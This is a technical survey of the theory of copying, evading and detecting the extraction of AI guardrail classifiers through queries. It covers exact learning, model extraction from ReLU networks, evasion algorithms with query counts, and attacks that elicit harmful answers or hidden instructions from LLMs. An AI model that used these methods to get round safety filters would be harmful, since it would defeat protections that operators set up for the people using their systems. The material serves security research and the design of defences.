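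For single secret strings, the hardest labelling is the one that allows everything. A specifying set for it must contain all but one of the strings, so ETD(C) is 2ⁿ − 1, which is also the number of queries the learner needs. For the length limits, ETD(C) is only 2. If a labelling blocks a short message and allows a longer one, those two messages rule out every limit. Otherwise, messages of the two lengths on either side of the limit are enough to identify it. With 1,000 possible limits, the lower and upper bounds are 2 and 20 queries, and binary search takes 10.

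The upper bound is useless for infinite classes because log₂|C| is infinite. Wang and Dughmi study approximate copying of such classes and show that a natural extension of the teaching dimension does not determine which of them a learner can copy with only about log(1/ε) membership queries. They conjecture that this depends on a measure based on halving, but nobody has proved it.

### Certificates: adding equivalence queries

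With equivalence queries, a learner can check a candidate directly, so it needs membership queries only to rule out majority verdicts that it isn't allowed to propose. Suppose every hypothesis must belong to the class C. A certificate for a rule outside C is a set of inputs on which every rule in C disagrees with it at least once. Let q be the smallest number such that every outside rule has a certificate of at most q inputs. Lisa Hellerstein and colleagues, and independently Hegedűs, proved that the total number of queries of both kinds lies between q and q · log₂|C|. *Polynomial Certificates for Propositional Classes* (Arias, Feigelson and colleagues, 2006) gives a more general version, in which the hypotheses may be somewhat larger than the target.

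The upper bound again uses majority vote. If the majority rule belongs to the class, the learner proposes it, and any counterexample removes at least half of the candidates. If it doesn't, the learner submits the inputs in the majority rule's certificate. The target must disagree with the majority on at least one of these inputs, and that disagreement also removes at least half of the candidates.

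Certificates explain why a small change to a class can make an enormous difference. When each rule in the class blocks a single secret string, the rule that allows everything lies outside the class, and its certificate has to contain all 2ⁿ strings. If that rule is added to the class, every rule still outside blocks at least two strings, and any two strings it blocks form a certificate, so q falls from 2ⁿ to 2. The learner can propose "allow everything" and is either right or receives the secret string as the counterexample, as Angluin pointed out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990).

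Chase and Freitag (2020), in *Bounds in query learning*, replace log₂|C| with a quantity that can be much smaller, the Littlestone dimension d. Imagine choosing inputs one at a time, each depending on the answers so far, so that both answers are always possible for some remaining rule. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds for which this can be guaranteed, whatever the answers. For single secret strings it is 1, because the answer "blocked" settles everything at once. If c is the "consistency dimension", which plays the part of certificate size, and is at least 2, then

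(c − 1)d + 1

queries are enough. For secret strings this comes to 2ⁿ, including the final equivalence query, which is exactly right. The older bound is n times larger.

Chase and Freitag's bound also works for infinite classes, provided that c and d are both finite. They prove that a family of classes needs only polynomially many queries if and only if c and d both grow polynomially. For automata with n states over two symbols, their method takes on the order of n³ log n membership queries, however long the counterexamples are. So a learner can avoid any dependence on counterexample length by making more queries.

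### Forbidden combinations

Many written policies block combinations of features that are harmless separately. A company might allow messages that name a private person and messages that ask for a home address, but block any that do both. Theorists call such a rule a monotone disjunctive normal form (DNF) formula. It lists combinations of features and blocks any message that has every feature in at least one of them. "Monotone" means adding features to a blocked message never makes it acceptable.

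Angluin's algorithm for this class starts with the hypothesis that the filter allows everything and adds one combination at a time. The learner makes an equivalence query and receives a message that the filter blocks but the hypothesis allows. It then removes the message's features one by one, submitting the shortened message each time. If the filter still blocks the message, the learner leaves that feature out; otherwise, it puts the feature back. The remaining features form a minimal blocked combination, which the learner adds to the hypothesis.

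Suppose that the features are a weapon, a request for instructions, a named person, a request for an address, and slang. The filter blocks weapon plus instructions, and person plus address. If the first counterexample contains a weapon, instructions, a person and slang, the learner makes four membership queries:

| Feature removed | Features submitted | Verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| weapon | instructions, person, slang | allow | put back |
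| instructions | weapon, person, slang | allow | put back |
| person | weapon, instructions, slang | block | leave out |
| slang | weapon, instructions | block | leave out |

The learner has found the first combination. It finds the second in the same way from another counterexample, and a third equivalence query confirms that the copy is correct.

With n features and m combinations, the algorithm makes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. For 40 features and 10 combinations, that is 11 equivalence queries and 400 membership queries, although there are about a trillion possible sets of features. There are about 2^378 policies of this size, so the counting bound is about 378 queries, and it would be hard to do much better than 400 with membership queries alone. The calculation assumes that the learner knows the 40 features and can write a message with any chosen set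 of them, which is easier when the input is a set of check boxes than when it is prose.

The same policy shows what a certificate looks like. Suppose the learner's majority rule has at least eleven combinations, none of them redundant, but the policy can have at most ten. Arias and colleagues take eleven of the rule's combinations and, for each, the message with exactly those features. The majority rule blocks all eleven messages. For each pair, they add the message with only the features the two share, which the majority rule allows. No policy with at most ten combinations can match all these verdicts. To block all eleven messages, such a policy would have to use one combination to block two of them, and that combination would also block the message with their shared features. The certificate has 11 + 55 = 66 messages. Multiplying 66 by 378 gives an upper bound of about 25,000 queries, roughly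 60 times what Angluin's algorithm needs, so a general theorem's bound can be far too high for a particular class.

A teacher needs far fewer messages than a learner. For ten combinations of three features each, Goldman and Kearns's method uses at most 40 messages. The teacher shows each combination alone, labelled "blocked", and then the same message with each feature removed in turn, labelled "allowed". But the learner must know beforehand that there are no more than ten combinations, because no set of such messages can rule out a hidden eleventh.

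Angluin's result depends on counterexamples. She constructs policies in which the 40 features form 20 pairs. The filter blocks any message that contains both members of a pair, or that contains a secret combination of one feature from each pair. Only one message is blocked by the secret combination alone, and it could be any of 2^20. If equivalence queries return only "yes" or "no", the learner needs at least 1,048,575 queries in the worst case, even though the policy has just 21 blocked combinations.

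If no combination has more than three features, a learner can avoid equivalence queries by submitting every message with one, two or three of the 40 features, which takes 10,700 membership queries. In *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014) describe algorithms that need far fewer queries when the number and size of combinations are limited, with query counts close to the lower bounds. If an approximate copy is enough, random labelled examples can replace the equivalence queries, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025).

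### When few queries are not enough

Majority vote over 2^378 policies needs few queries, but no computer could carry it out. Angluin's algorithm avoids that computation for forbidden combinations, but a similarly efficient algorithm for several broader classes would break widely used cryptography.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* established this for learners that see only random labelled examples. Membership queries remove the obstacle for automata, since L* runs in polynomial time. Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991) showed that they don't remove it for many other classes, including general logical formulas, context-free grammars, and rules that block a string if any of several automata blocks it. This result assumes that at least one of three problems, which include factoring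 certain large numbers and inverting RSA encryption, is intractable.

The proof builds a filter from a public-key system that encrypts single bits. The filter decrypts each string and blocks it if the result is 1, so a membership query is a request to decrypt a chosen string. The learner can make its own labelled examples by encrypting random bits with the public key. If it could predict whether the filter blocks a new encrypted bit, it could read the bit without the secret key. Assuming the underlying problem is hard, some encryption systems are secure even against attackers who can first have other strings decrypted, so no polynomial-time learner can copy a filter built from such a system, even approximately.

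The learner can get enough information to copy the filter closely, but computing the copy is hard. Suppose the secret key has 2,048 bits, so there are at most 2^2048 candidate filters. By a standard calculation, about 28,500 random labelled examples are enough, with 99% probability, to rule out every candidate that disagrees with the target on more than 5% of inputs. Any key that fits the examples would then do, but finding one would amount to breaking the encryption.

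The result about several automata is the closest to real guardrails, because operators often run many pattern filters and block a message if any filter matches. L* can learn the combined rule as one automaton, but that automaton may be exponentially larger than its parts. Ten filters with ten states each could need up to ten billion states when combined. However, the hardness proof depends on filters that together carry out a decryption, which ordinary lists of phrases and number formats don't do.

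It is harder to say how many queries policies with "unless" clauses need. These policies are DNF formulas in which some features must be absent, so they are not monotone. Angluin and Kharitonov prove a result that holds if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Either polynomial-time learners can predict DNF formulas without membership queries, at least when the formulas and the distribution of inputs are not too complex, or they can't predict them even with membership queries. To prove this, they attach a digital signature to each input and build a rule that rejects any input whose signature is invalid. The learner can't forge signatures, so its only informative queries are about inputs it has already seen with their labels. The argument uses distributions that the learner may be unable to sample for itself, and Angluin and Kharitonov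 left open whether membership queries help when it can.

If one-way functions exist, even monotone rules can be hard to learn. Lee shows this in *On the Learnability of Monotone Functions* for rules computed by monotone circuits of polynomial size. Such a circuit can represent a policy with far too many forbidden combinations to list, and Angluin's algorithm has to find every one of them.

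## Trained classifiers: bounds on copying, evading and detecting

A trained classifier turns each input into numbers, called features, and combines them into a score that determines whether the guardrail blocks the input. It has no list of phrases or forbidden combinations to recover, so a learner has to copy it by finding the boundary between blocked and allowed inputs. This takes few queries if the score is a weighted sum of the features and the learner can set each feature freely. Some neural networks are impossible to copy in practice, although researchers have copied small ones using only their decisions.

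### Linear rules

A linear rule gives each of d features a weight, adds up the weighted features and blocks the input if the total exceeds a threshold. The boundary is a straight line if there are two features, a plane if there are three and a hyperplane if there are more.

With one feature, the learner only has to find a threshold. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Binary search then locates the threshold to within 0.01 in seven queries. A learner with random labelled examples knows only that the threshold lies between the highest allowed example and the lowest blocked one. Once that gap has shrunk to 0.01, only one new example in a hundred falls inside it and narrows it further. In general, to locate the threshold to within ε, random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε examples, while binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) queries.

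A linear rule over d features changes its verdict exactly once along a straight line from an allowed input to a blocked one, so the learner can use binary search to find a point very close to the boundary. Since d such points normally fix a hyperplane, about d·log₂(1/ε) queries are enough, plus a few more per search because small errors in the points can tilt the hyperplane. No method can do much better, because there are roughly (1/ε)^d distinguishable hyperplanes and each answer is one bit. Random sampling needs about d/ε examples. With 100 features, the two formulas give about 660 chosen queries and 10,000 random examples for ε = 0.01, and about 1,000 and 100,000 for ε = 0.001.

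A learner can achieve a similar reduction in queries without writing its own inputs. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) studies active learning, in which the learner sees unlabelled inputs and chooses which ones to have labelled. It presents an active learner that needs exponentially fewer labels than any learner using random examples. The proof covers log-concave distributions, which include the bell curve and the uniform distribution over any convex shape, as well as some nearly log-concave distributions. Real prompts cluster by topic, so the proof may not apply to them.

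The saving also depends on the target. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) shows that the number of labels needed varies with the distribution of inputs, the particular rule and the accuracy required. If a filter blocks one ordinary message in a thousand, a learner that doesn't know any blocked message needs about a thousand random tries to find one. It can't search for the boundary between blocked and allowed messages until it does. An attacker usually knows a request that the guardrail will refuse, but an auditor looking for unexpected blocks may not.

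If a classifier blocks several separate regions, a search along a line finds only the ones the line crosses, which is why Wang and Dughmi found intervals so much harder than thresholds. A wrong answer can also send a binary search into the wrong half. Active learning helps less when the learner wants only a rough copy. At ε = 0.1, random sampling needs only about three times as many labels.

### Model extraction as active learning

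Security researchers call copying a model through its public interface "model extraction". *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) equates this with active learning in which the learner writes its own inputs. The paper's definition of a successful attack matches approximate learning from membership queries. An attacker who knows the concept class submits a limited number of inputs and must output a surrogate whose error is probably at most ε. Every algorithm for this kind of learning is therefore an attack that needs the same number of queries. Lower bounds also apply to attackers who see only the labels, so if every learner needs at least a million queries, these attackers do too.

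The definition leaves out equivalence queries because none of the commercial services that Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined answered them. With labels alone, Chandrasekaran and colleagues could copy most linear rules in about 900 queries, which cost about nine cents at Amazon's prices.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also consider decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests. An algorithm by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour copies a tree with m nodes over n yes-or-no features to within error ε, and the number of queries it needs is polynomial in n, m and 1/ε. For support vector machines with curved boundaries, Chandrasekaran's team generated random inputs, queried the one closest to the current surrogate's boundary and retrained the surrogate after each answer. This method was 5 to 224 times more efficient than an earlier attack.

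These query counts don't translate directly into fidelity. A learner that writes its own inputs may not know what real traffic looks like, so the theory often measures error in other ways, such as the distance between the surrogate's weights and the guardrail's. A surrogate with almost the right weights could still disagree with the guardrail on many real messages if those messages lie close to the decision boundary.

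Experimental query counts can also mislead because they leave out the value of data the attacker already had. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) points out that some extraction papers report copying complex models with one or two thousand queries, while research on active learning reports less impressive results in the same settings. It argues that the apparent saving comes mostly from the attacker's existing data. Someone with a large collection of realistic prompts could build a reasonable safety classifier with few labels from any source.

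### The worst case for neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. In the networks that theorists study most, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This operation is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that copying even a small ReLU network exactly can take too many queries to be practical. Three neurons can produce a bump, which is an output that is positive only when one feature lies in a narrow range. With 3k neurons, a network can have a bump for each of k features, and one further neuron can respond only when all k features are in range. The network then outputs zero everywhere except in one small box. If each feature can take p values, there are p^k possible boxes, and the learner has to find the right one by trying them one by one. With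 10 features and 256 values each, the learner may need about 10^24 queries to copy a network with about 30 neurons. Seeing exact scores doesn't help the learner find the box, because the score is zero everywhere outside it.

Checking a copy can be just as hard. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks always give the same output is NP-hard, even with access to all their weights. Their proof builds a network that can output a nonzero value only if some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target value. Comparing it with a network that always outputs zero would solve this subset sum problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. So an efficient extraction method has to make assumptions about the network it copies.

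Das and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to learn a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth, if the learner uses only noisy averages over its data. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, learns this way. Jagielski and colleagues apply the result to extraction, but a trained guardrail doesn't have random weights and may be much easier to imitate.

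### Copying a ReLU network from its labels

Each neuron in a ReLU network switches on or off across a surface in the input space. The network is linear in each region between these surfaces, so the boundary between two labels is flat within a region and bends where it crosses a neuron's surface. Someone who sees only labels can use these bends to find the neurons.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that could in theory recover a network exactly from its output labels alone. It needed only a polynomial number of queries, but its running time grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) made the running time polynomial as well. Its attack finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search,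 follows the boundary until it bends, and measures its direction on either side of the bend. Two bends caused by the same first-layer neuron are normally enough to determine the neuron's weights, except for their overall scale, which doesn't matter, and their sign. The sign determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active, and the attack infers it from how soon the boundary bends again in each direction. Once a layer is known, the attack subtracts its effect and moves on to the next.

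Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours. These times don't cover a complete attack from outside, because the researchers assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, calculated the boundary's direction from the network itself instead of through queries, and left out the time needed to work out which bends belonged to the same neuron.

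The polynomial bound also depends on making every neuron switch on and off. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) trained networks with 20 layers and found neurons that almost never switched. The probability of a switch fell exponentially with depth, so observing one takes exponentially many queries. Ignoring a neuron that is always on introduces errors in every later layer. They instead recover its effect from the neurons in the next layer, which produces a copy that is correct as long as the neuron stays on.

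The same three researchers later carried out the whole attack from outside on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). They worked out the signs from bends they had already collected, with no further queries. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports another method that recovers all the signs in polynomial time. The target networks classified small images and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with them on 98.5% to 100% of random noise inputs, but these figures don't show how well the copies handled actual images.

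The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each one with six. It used nearly all of them to collect bends. Each bend took roughly 265,000 queries, because measuring a boundary's direction requires a separate binary search for each of the 784 pixels. The smaller networks have only about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. At ten queries a second, copying one of these smaller networks would take 17 years.

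### Why text is different

All these attacks on networks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of real numbers as an input, and faces a network that computes with high precision. Because there is always another real-valued input between any two, a binary search can halve the distance between them dozens of times, and each answer gives one more binary digit of the boundary's position. To measure the boundary's direction, the attacker must also be able to change one coordinate by a tiny amount without changing the others.

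A prompt is a sequence of tokens, so a learner can't move smoothly from a bread recipe to a request for a weapon. It can mix words from both, but each changed word makes the features jump, and the classifier's verdict may flip several times along the way. The classifier converts each token into a list of real numbers, but an outsider can submit only the lists that correspond to actual tokens. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise the same issue for support vector machines, where a query computed in feature space is usable only if some real input has those features.

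When its features are all yes-or-no, even a linear rule can be very hard to copy exactly. Suppose a filter gives almost equal weights to 40 features, blocks every message with more than 20 of them and allows every message with fewer than 20. Small differences between the weights then decide the outcome for messages with exactly 20. For any combination of 20 features, some choice of weights makes the filter block that combination and allow all other combinations of 20. There are about 138 billion such combinations, and each query that returns "allowed" rules out only one. Knowing some blocked and allowed messages in advance doesn't help. As with secret strings, an approximate copy can ignore the one blocked combination of 20.

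### Why evasion can be cheaper

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines evasion as a formal problem. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, and has a cost function that measures how far a changed message is from the ideal one. The goal is to find an allowed message whose cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, using a polynomial number of queries.

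For linear rules with real-valued features, they proved that an attacker can find an evasion with a cost as close to the minimum as desired, if the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight relative to its cost. Their method for finding this evasion also recovers the boundary, so in this case evading the filter is not much easier than copying it.

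With yes-or-no features, evading a filter can take far fewer queries than copying it exactly. Suppose the attacker wants to change as few features of the ideal message as possible. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from the allowed message and tries to undo a change or replace two changes with one, keeping each improvement that the filter allows. When no more improvements are possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. For the filter with 40 features, this takes at most about 102,000 queries, while an exact copy may take 138 billion.

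*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers whose blocked or allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These classifiers include linear rules, and anomaly detectors that allow everything within a certain distance of a central point. The attacker doesn't need to work out the boundary, which is hard in general for convex regions.

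The reason is easiest to see when the blocked region is convex and the attacker wants to keep the total size of the changes small. The attacker sets a limit on that total and changes one feature at a time by the full amount, once upwards and once downwards. With d features, this takes 2d queries. If the filter allows any of these inputs, the attacker has an evasion within the limit. If it blocks them all, it must also block every other input within the limit, because those inputs lie between the ones tried and the blocked region is convex. The attacker then tries a larger limit. With 100 features, ten rounds of binary search on the limit take at most 2,000 queries, however complicated the shape of the blocked region.

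Evading a filter can be as hard as copying it, for example when the filter blocks everything except one secret phrase. Guardrails on general chatbots have to allow most requests, so attackers have plenty of allowed inputs to start from. But the blocked region of a neural network may not be convex, and a small change in features may destroy a message's meaning, so neither proof gives a query count for evading a real LLM guardrail.

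A good copy can still help an attacker evade the original. When Jagielski and colleagues recovered two-layer image classifiers almost exactly, every misleading image they made with a copy also fooled the original. Their attack relied on seeing the original's precise scores.

### How much each answer reveals

Seeing a score can let a learner copy a linear rule with far fewer queries. In logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier, the score is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The learner can calculate a from the score, so each answer gives one linear equation for the d weights and the constant. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain, d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all. If the 40-feature filter returned such a score to enough decimal places, the learner could submit an empty message and then each feature alone, and would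 have an exact copy after 41 queries.

Information theory gives a more general lower bound. Suppose that there are K equally likely candidate rules and the learner may name the wrong one with probability at most δ. If one answer carries at most I bits of information about the target, the number of queries is at least

((1 − δ)·log₂K − 1)/I.

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin use a bound of this form to study attacks on LLMs. For the 2^378 policies made of forbidden combinations, with δ = 0.01 and one-bit answers, the minimum is about 373 queries. An answer with 13 yes-or-no category flags carries at most 13 bits, which lowers the minimum to 29. A single score with six decimal places carries at most about 20 bits, which lowers it to 19. If a guardrail showed 100 tokens of reasoning, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, an answer could carry more than 1,600 bits, and the bound would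 no longer rule out copying the policy with one query. Copying it with one query is plausible, because the reasoning might quote the policy.

A one-bit answer often carries much less than one bit of information. If the learner is already 99% sure that the guardrail will allow an input, the answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average. The 40-feature filter is so hard to copy because nearly every answer is almost certain in advance. A score shows how much each feature contributes even when the verdict stays the same, so it reduces the number of queries from 138 billion to 41, although it carries only a few dozen times as many bits as a verdict.

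Kaneko and Baldwin's main formula sets a minimum of log₂(1/ε)/I queries for an attack, where ε is the probability of failure and I is the number of bits each reply leaks about the attacker's target. This can't hold in general, because one reliable answer can settle a yes-or-no question with no chance of failure. They also tested attacks on seven LLMs that aimed to get harmful answers, reveal hidden instructions or recover text that the model had been made to forget. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities of its tokens, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's reasoning. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the combined saving from probabilities and reasoning at only about a factor of ten. None of the attacks tried to copy a guardrail, so these figures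 show how much extra information helps with evasion and extracting text.

### Detecting an extraction attempt

An operator can also look for suspicious queries. The binary searches in this section would be easy to spot, since they produce long runs of nearly identical inputs close to the boundary. But Jagielski and colleagues note that attacks with a fixed set of queries, chosen without regard to the answers, can get past pattern-based detectors. An attacker who submits ordinary messages and trains on the verdicts looks like an ordinary user. This random sampling is slower, however, and needs about d/ε labels for a linear rule instead of d·log(1/ε). If a detector could force every attacker to sample this way, it could protect any classifier that is hard to learn from random examples.

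Ari Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves a limit on defences that decide whether to serve a client by examining the client's queries. If such a defence runs in polynomial time and lets honest clients use the model, it cannot stop every efficient extraction attack on models that a decision tree of polynomial size can represent. The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard enough.

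In that problem, someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, they report whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of the reports are wrong. Cryptographers believe that finding the secret set takes a very long time, and that without it the reports look like coin tosses. Karchmer's attack uses this to disguise its queries, which look random to any efficient detector but have a hidden structure that lets the attacker interpret the answers. A detector that recognised them would also solve the parity problem. The attack builds on "covert learning", which Karchmer had developed with Ran Canetti.

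Decision trees are a natural setting for such a result because Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm learns them efficiently from chosen queries, while nobody knows an efficient way to learn them from random examples. A detector that ruled out chosen queries would therefore offer real protection. The theorem doesn't show that detection fails against every attacker. Its disguised queries are also strings of bits that look random, and a guardrail could immediately reject a stream of random characters. To use the same trick on a chatbot, an attacker would have to hide the queries' structure in fluent, plausible text, and the theorem doesn't show how to do that.

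The theorem also leaves out defences that use information other than the queries. An operator can check who its customers are, limit the number of queries per person, charge for each query, or refuse to serve people it doesn't trust. Identity checks matter because, without them, an attacker can get around a limit by opening more accounts. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control of them, proves that some limit is unavoidable. No scheme can be perfectly secure if an attacker with unlimited computing power can also make unlimited queries. To prevent a copy with error ε, the number of answers must stay below a constant times

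(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where d here measures the complexity of the class of models. That cap assumes random queries, so staying below it doesn't guarantee safety. For a linear rule with 100 features and ε = 0.05, the formula gives roughly 40,000 times the constant, while a learner that can choose real-valued inputs needs only about 430 queries.

How much a query limit helps therefore depends on the attack. At 1,000 queries per account per day, someone could copy that linear rule in an afternoon. Ito and colleagues' attack on the smaller networks would take more than 14 years, even with 1,000 accounts.

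## Doing without an equivalence oracle

L* and Angluin's algorithm for forbidden combinations both need an equivalence oracle, a source of answers to equivalence queries, and no guardrail provides one. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) notes that many practical systems can answer membership queries, but that answering equivalence queries is "almost always infeasible". Someone copying a guardrail therefore has to check each hypothesis with more membership queries. The choice of inputs determines how many queries the check takes and what passing it proves.

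### The password argument

A learner that can make only membership queries may need exponentially many of them, even if it knows how many states the target has. Angluin describes the proof as an easy argument based on passwords.

Suppose a filter reads strings of 0s and 1s and blocks only one of them, a secret string of 40 bits. The smallest automaton for this rule has 42 states. It uses 41 to record how many bits have matched so far, from none to all 40, and one more for strings that can no longer match. Knowing the number of states doesn't help the learner, because the automaton for every other 40-bit string also has 42. As with the secret strings discussed earlier, each "allowed" answer rules out only one candidate. In the worst case, the learner needs 2^40 − 1 queries, or about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 3,500 years at ten queries a second.

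Here too, a single counterexample gives the secret away. If no later counterexample is longer, L* then needs at most about 5,500 membership queries.

The argument also assumes that the filter answers only "blocked" or "allowed". Fernando and colleagues study parsers, programs that read structured input, and many of these also reveal whether a rejected string could become valid if extended. If a filter gave the equivalent hint, a learner could find the secret string in 40 queries by testing one bit at a time. Fernando and colleagues' algorithm used such hints to learn a range of practical input formats accurately without equivalence queries, but a guardrail's stock refusal contains no such hint.

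### Random samples instead of equivalence queries

Angluin proposed a substitute for equivalence queries that does not guarantee an exact copy. The learner draws inputs at random from some distribution D, submits each one to the guardrail and compares the verdict with the hypothesis's prediction. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis and stops.

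The number of inputs follows from a short calculation. Suppose the hypothesis is bad, meaning that it disagrees with the target on more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D. The chance that it agrees on one random input is then less than 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees on all of q independent inputs is less than (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). The learner may test many hypotheses, and each test is another opportunity to accept a bad one. Angluin therefore allows the first test a failure probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, and the i-th δ/2^i. However many tests there are, these add up to less than δ. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2^i gives the size of the i-th test:

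q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2), rounded up.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes 369 inputs and the tenth takes 993. Ten full tests take about 6,800 in total. A failed test usually uses fewer inputs than a full one, because the learner can stop at the first counterexample.

High accuracy requires many inputs. With ε = 0.001, the first test takes 3,689 inputs, the tenth takes 9,928, and all ten take about 68,000, or nearly two hours at ten queries a second. Raising confidence adds far fewer inputs, only about 390 per test when δ is reduced from 0.05 to 0.001 at ε = 0.01.

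*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) shows that the total number of inputs grows with the square of the number of tests. A target with 100 states may need 100 tests, which would take up to 380,000 inputs at ε = 0.01 and 3.8 million at ε = 0.001. For comparison, if such a target reads keyboard characters, L* needs at most about 1.3 million membership queries to build its hypotheses. If the number of tests is known in advance to be at most 100, the learner can avoid most of the sampling by allowing each test the same failure probability, δ/100. Each test then takes 761 inputs at ε = 0.01, for a total of about 76,000.

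Here, only the number of tests depends on the size of the alphabet or the number of states. But the learner's surrogate is probably close to the target only on inputs from D, and may be wrong anywhere else.

### What agreement on ordinary traffic leaves open

When a guardrail blocks 1% of its traffic, a surrogate that allows everything has 99% fidelity, which meets the standard for ε = 0.01. The first test would still reject it about 98% of the time, because 369 random messages will probably include one that the guardrail blocks. But if the guardrail blocks only one message in 500, the useless surrogate passes the first test 48% of the time. Angluin's guarantee holds even then, because the surrogate's fidelity is 99.8%.

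The tolerance must therefore be small compared with the share of traffic the guardrail blocks. Suppose the guardrail blocks 1% of traffic and the learner should miss at most one in twenty blocked messages. This requires ε = 0.0005, which raises the first test to about 7,400 inputs and the tenth to about 19,900. If the guardrail blocks only 0.1% of traffic, each test needs ten times as many inputs.

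A surrogate that catches nearly all the blocked messages in ordinary traffic may still be wrong about unusual ones. Most messages are easy to classify, since recipes and spreadsheet questions are clearly allowed and crude requests for weapons are clearly blocked. Suppose one message in a thousand is a borderline case, such as a chemistry question with a worrying detail, and the surrogate misclassifies all of these and nothing else. It still has 99.9% fidelity, and it passes a test of 369 messages 69% of the time. An attacker who uses it to practise will write mostly borderline prompts, so it would be wrong almost every time.

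The guarantee also holds only for the distribution D from which the samples are drawn. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015), which uses the same substitute, defines correctness relative to the distribution that the tester samples. Angluin's proof requires the learner to have samples from D, but not to know D. An operator can draw these samples from its own logs, but an outsider has to use some other collection of prompts, and the guarantee then applies to that collection rather than to the operator's traffic.

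A learner can test more inputs near the boundary by sampling from a mixture. Suppose half the inputs are ordinary messages and half are borderline prompts, and the guardrail blocks 1% of the ordinary messages and half of the borderline prompts. It then blocks 25.5% of the mixture, so the surrogate that allows everything has a fidelity of 74.5%, and ten inputs will reveal a disagreement about 95% of the time.

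If the surrogate's error on the mixture is at most ε, its error on a part with weight w is at most ε/w. With two equal halves and ε = 0.01, the surrogate could be wrong on 2% of ordinary messages or 2% of borderline ones. Guaranteeing at most 1% on each requires ε = 0.005 and twice as many inputs. If borderline messages make up a tenth of the mixture and ε = 0.01, the surrogate could be wrong on 10% of them.

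A single fidelity figure for a mixture can also mislead. A surrogate with 95% fidelity on the equal mixture might match the guardrail on every ordinary message but only 90% of borderline ones, or the other way round, so the two figures should be reported separately. Someone also has to decide which prompts count as borderline, and if nobody includes prompts in Welsh, for example, the test provides no evidence about them.

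### Conformance testing

Conformance testing can prove that a copy is exact, but only under an assumption about the target's size. Engineers developed it to check whether a device meets its specification. A learner can use it to check whether the guardrail matches the learner's hypothesis.

The classic procedure is the W-method, due to Chow and Vasilevskii. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe how it builds its test inputs. Each has three parts:

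- a string that leads to one of the hypothesis's states
- any string of up to t + 1 symbols
- an ending from a set that can distinguish every pair of states in the hypothesis

If the target agrees with the hypothesis on all these inputs and has at most t more states than the hypothesis, the two agree on every input. The middle part is meant to reach states that the hypothesis lacks.

For the "ab" filter, the access strings and tests from the L* run can serve as the first and last parts. With t = 0, the method produces exactly the 17 strings that L* already submitted, so the finished table proves the copy correct without further queries if the target has no more than three states. Allowing for each extra state roughly triples the number of strings, because the alphabet has three letters.

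The growth is much steeper for larger targets. The right-hand column below is for a hypothesis with 100 states over 128 keyboard characters. It assumes seven endings, the fewest that could distinguish 100 states with yes-or-no verdicts, and counts duplicates.

| Extra states allowed for (t) | Strings for the "ab" filter | Strings for 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 52 | 11.6 million |
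| 2 | 157 | 1.5 billion |
| 3 | 472 | 189 billion |

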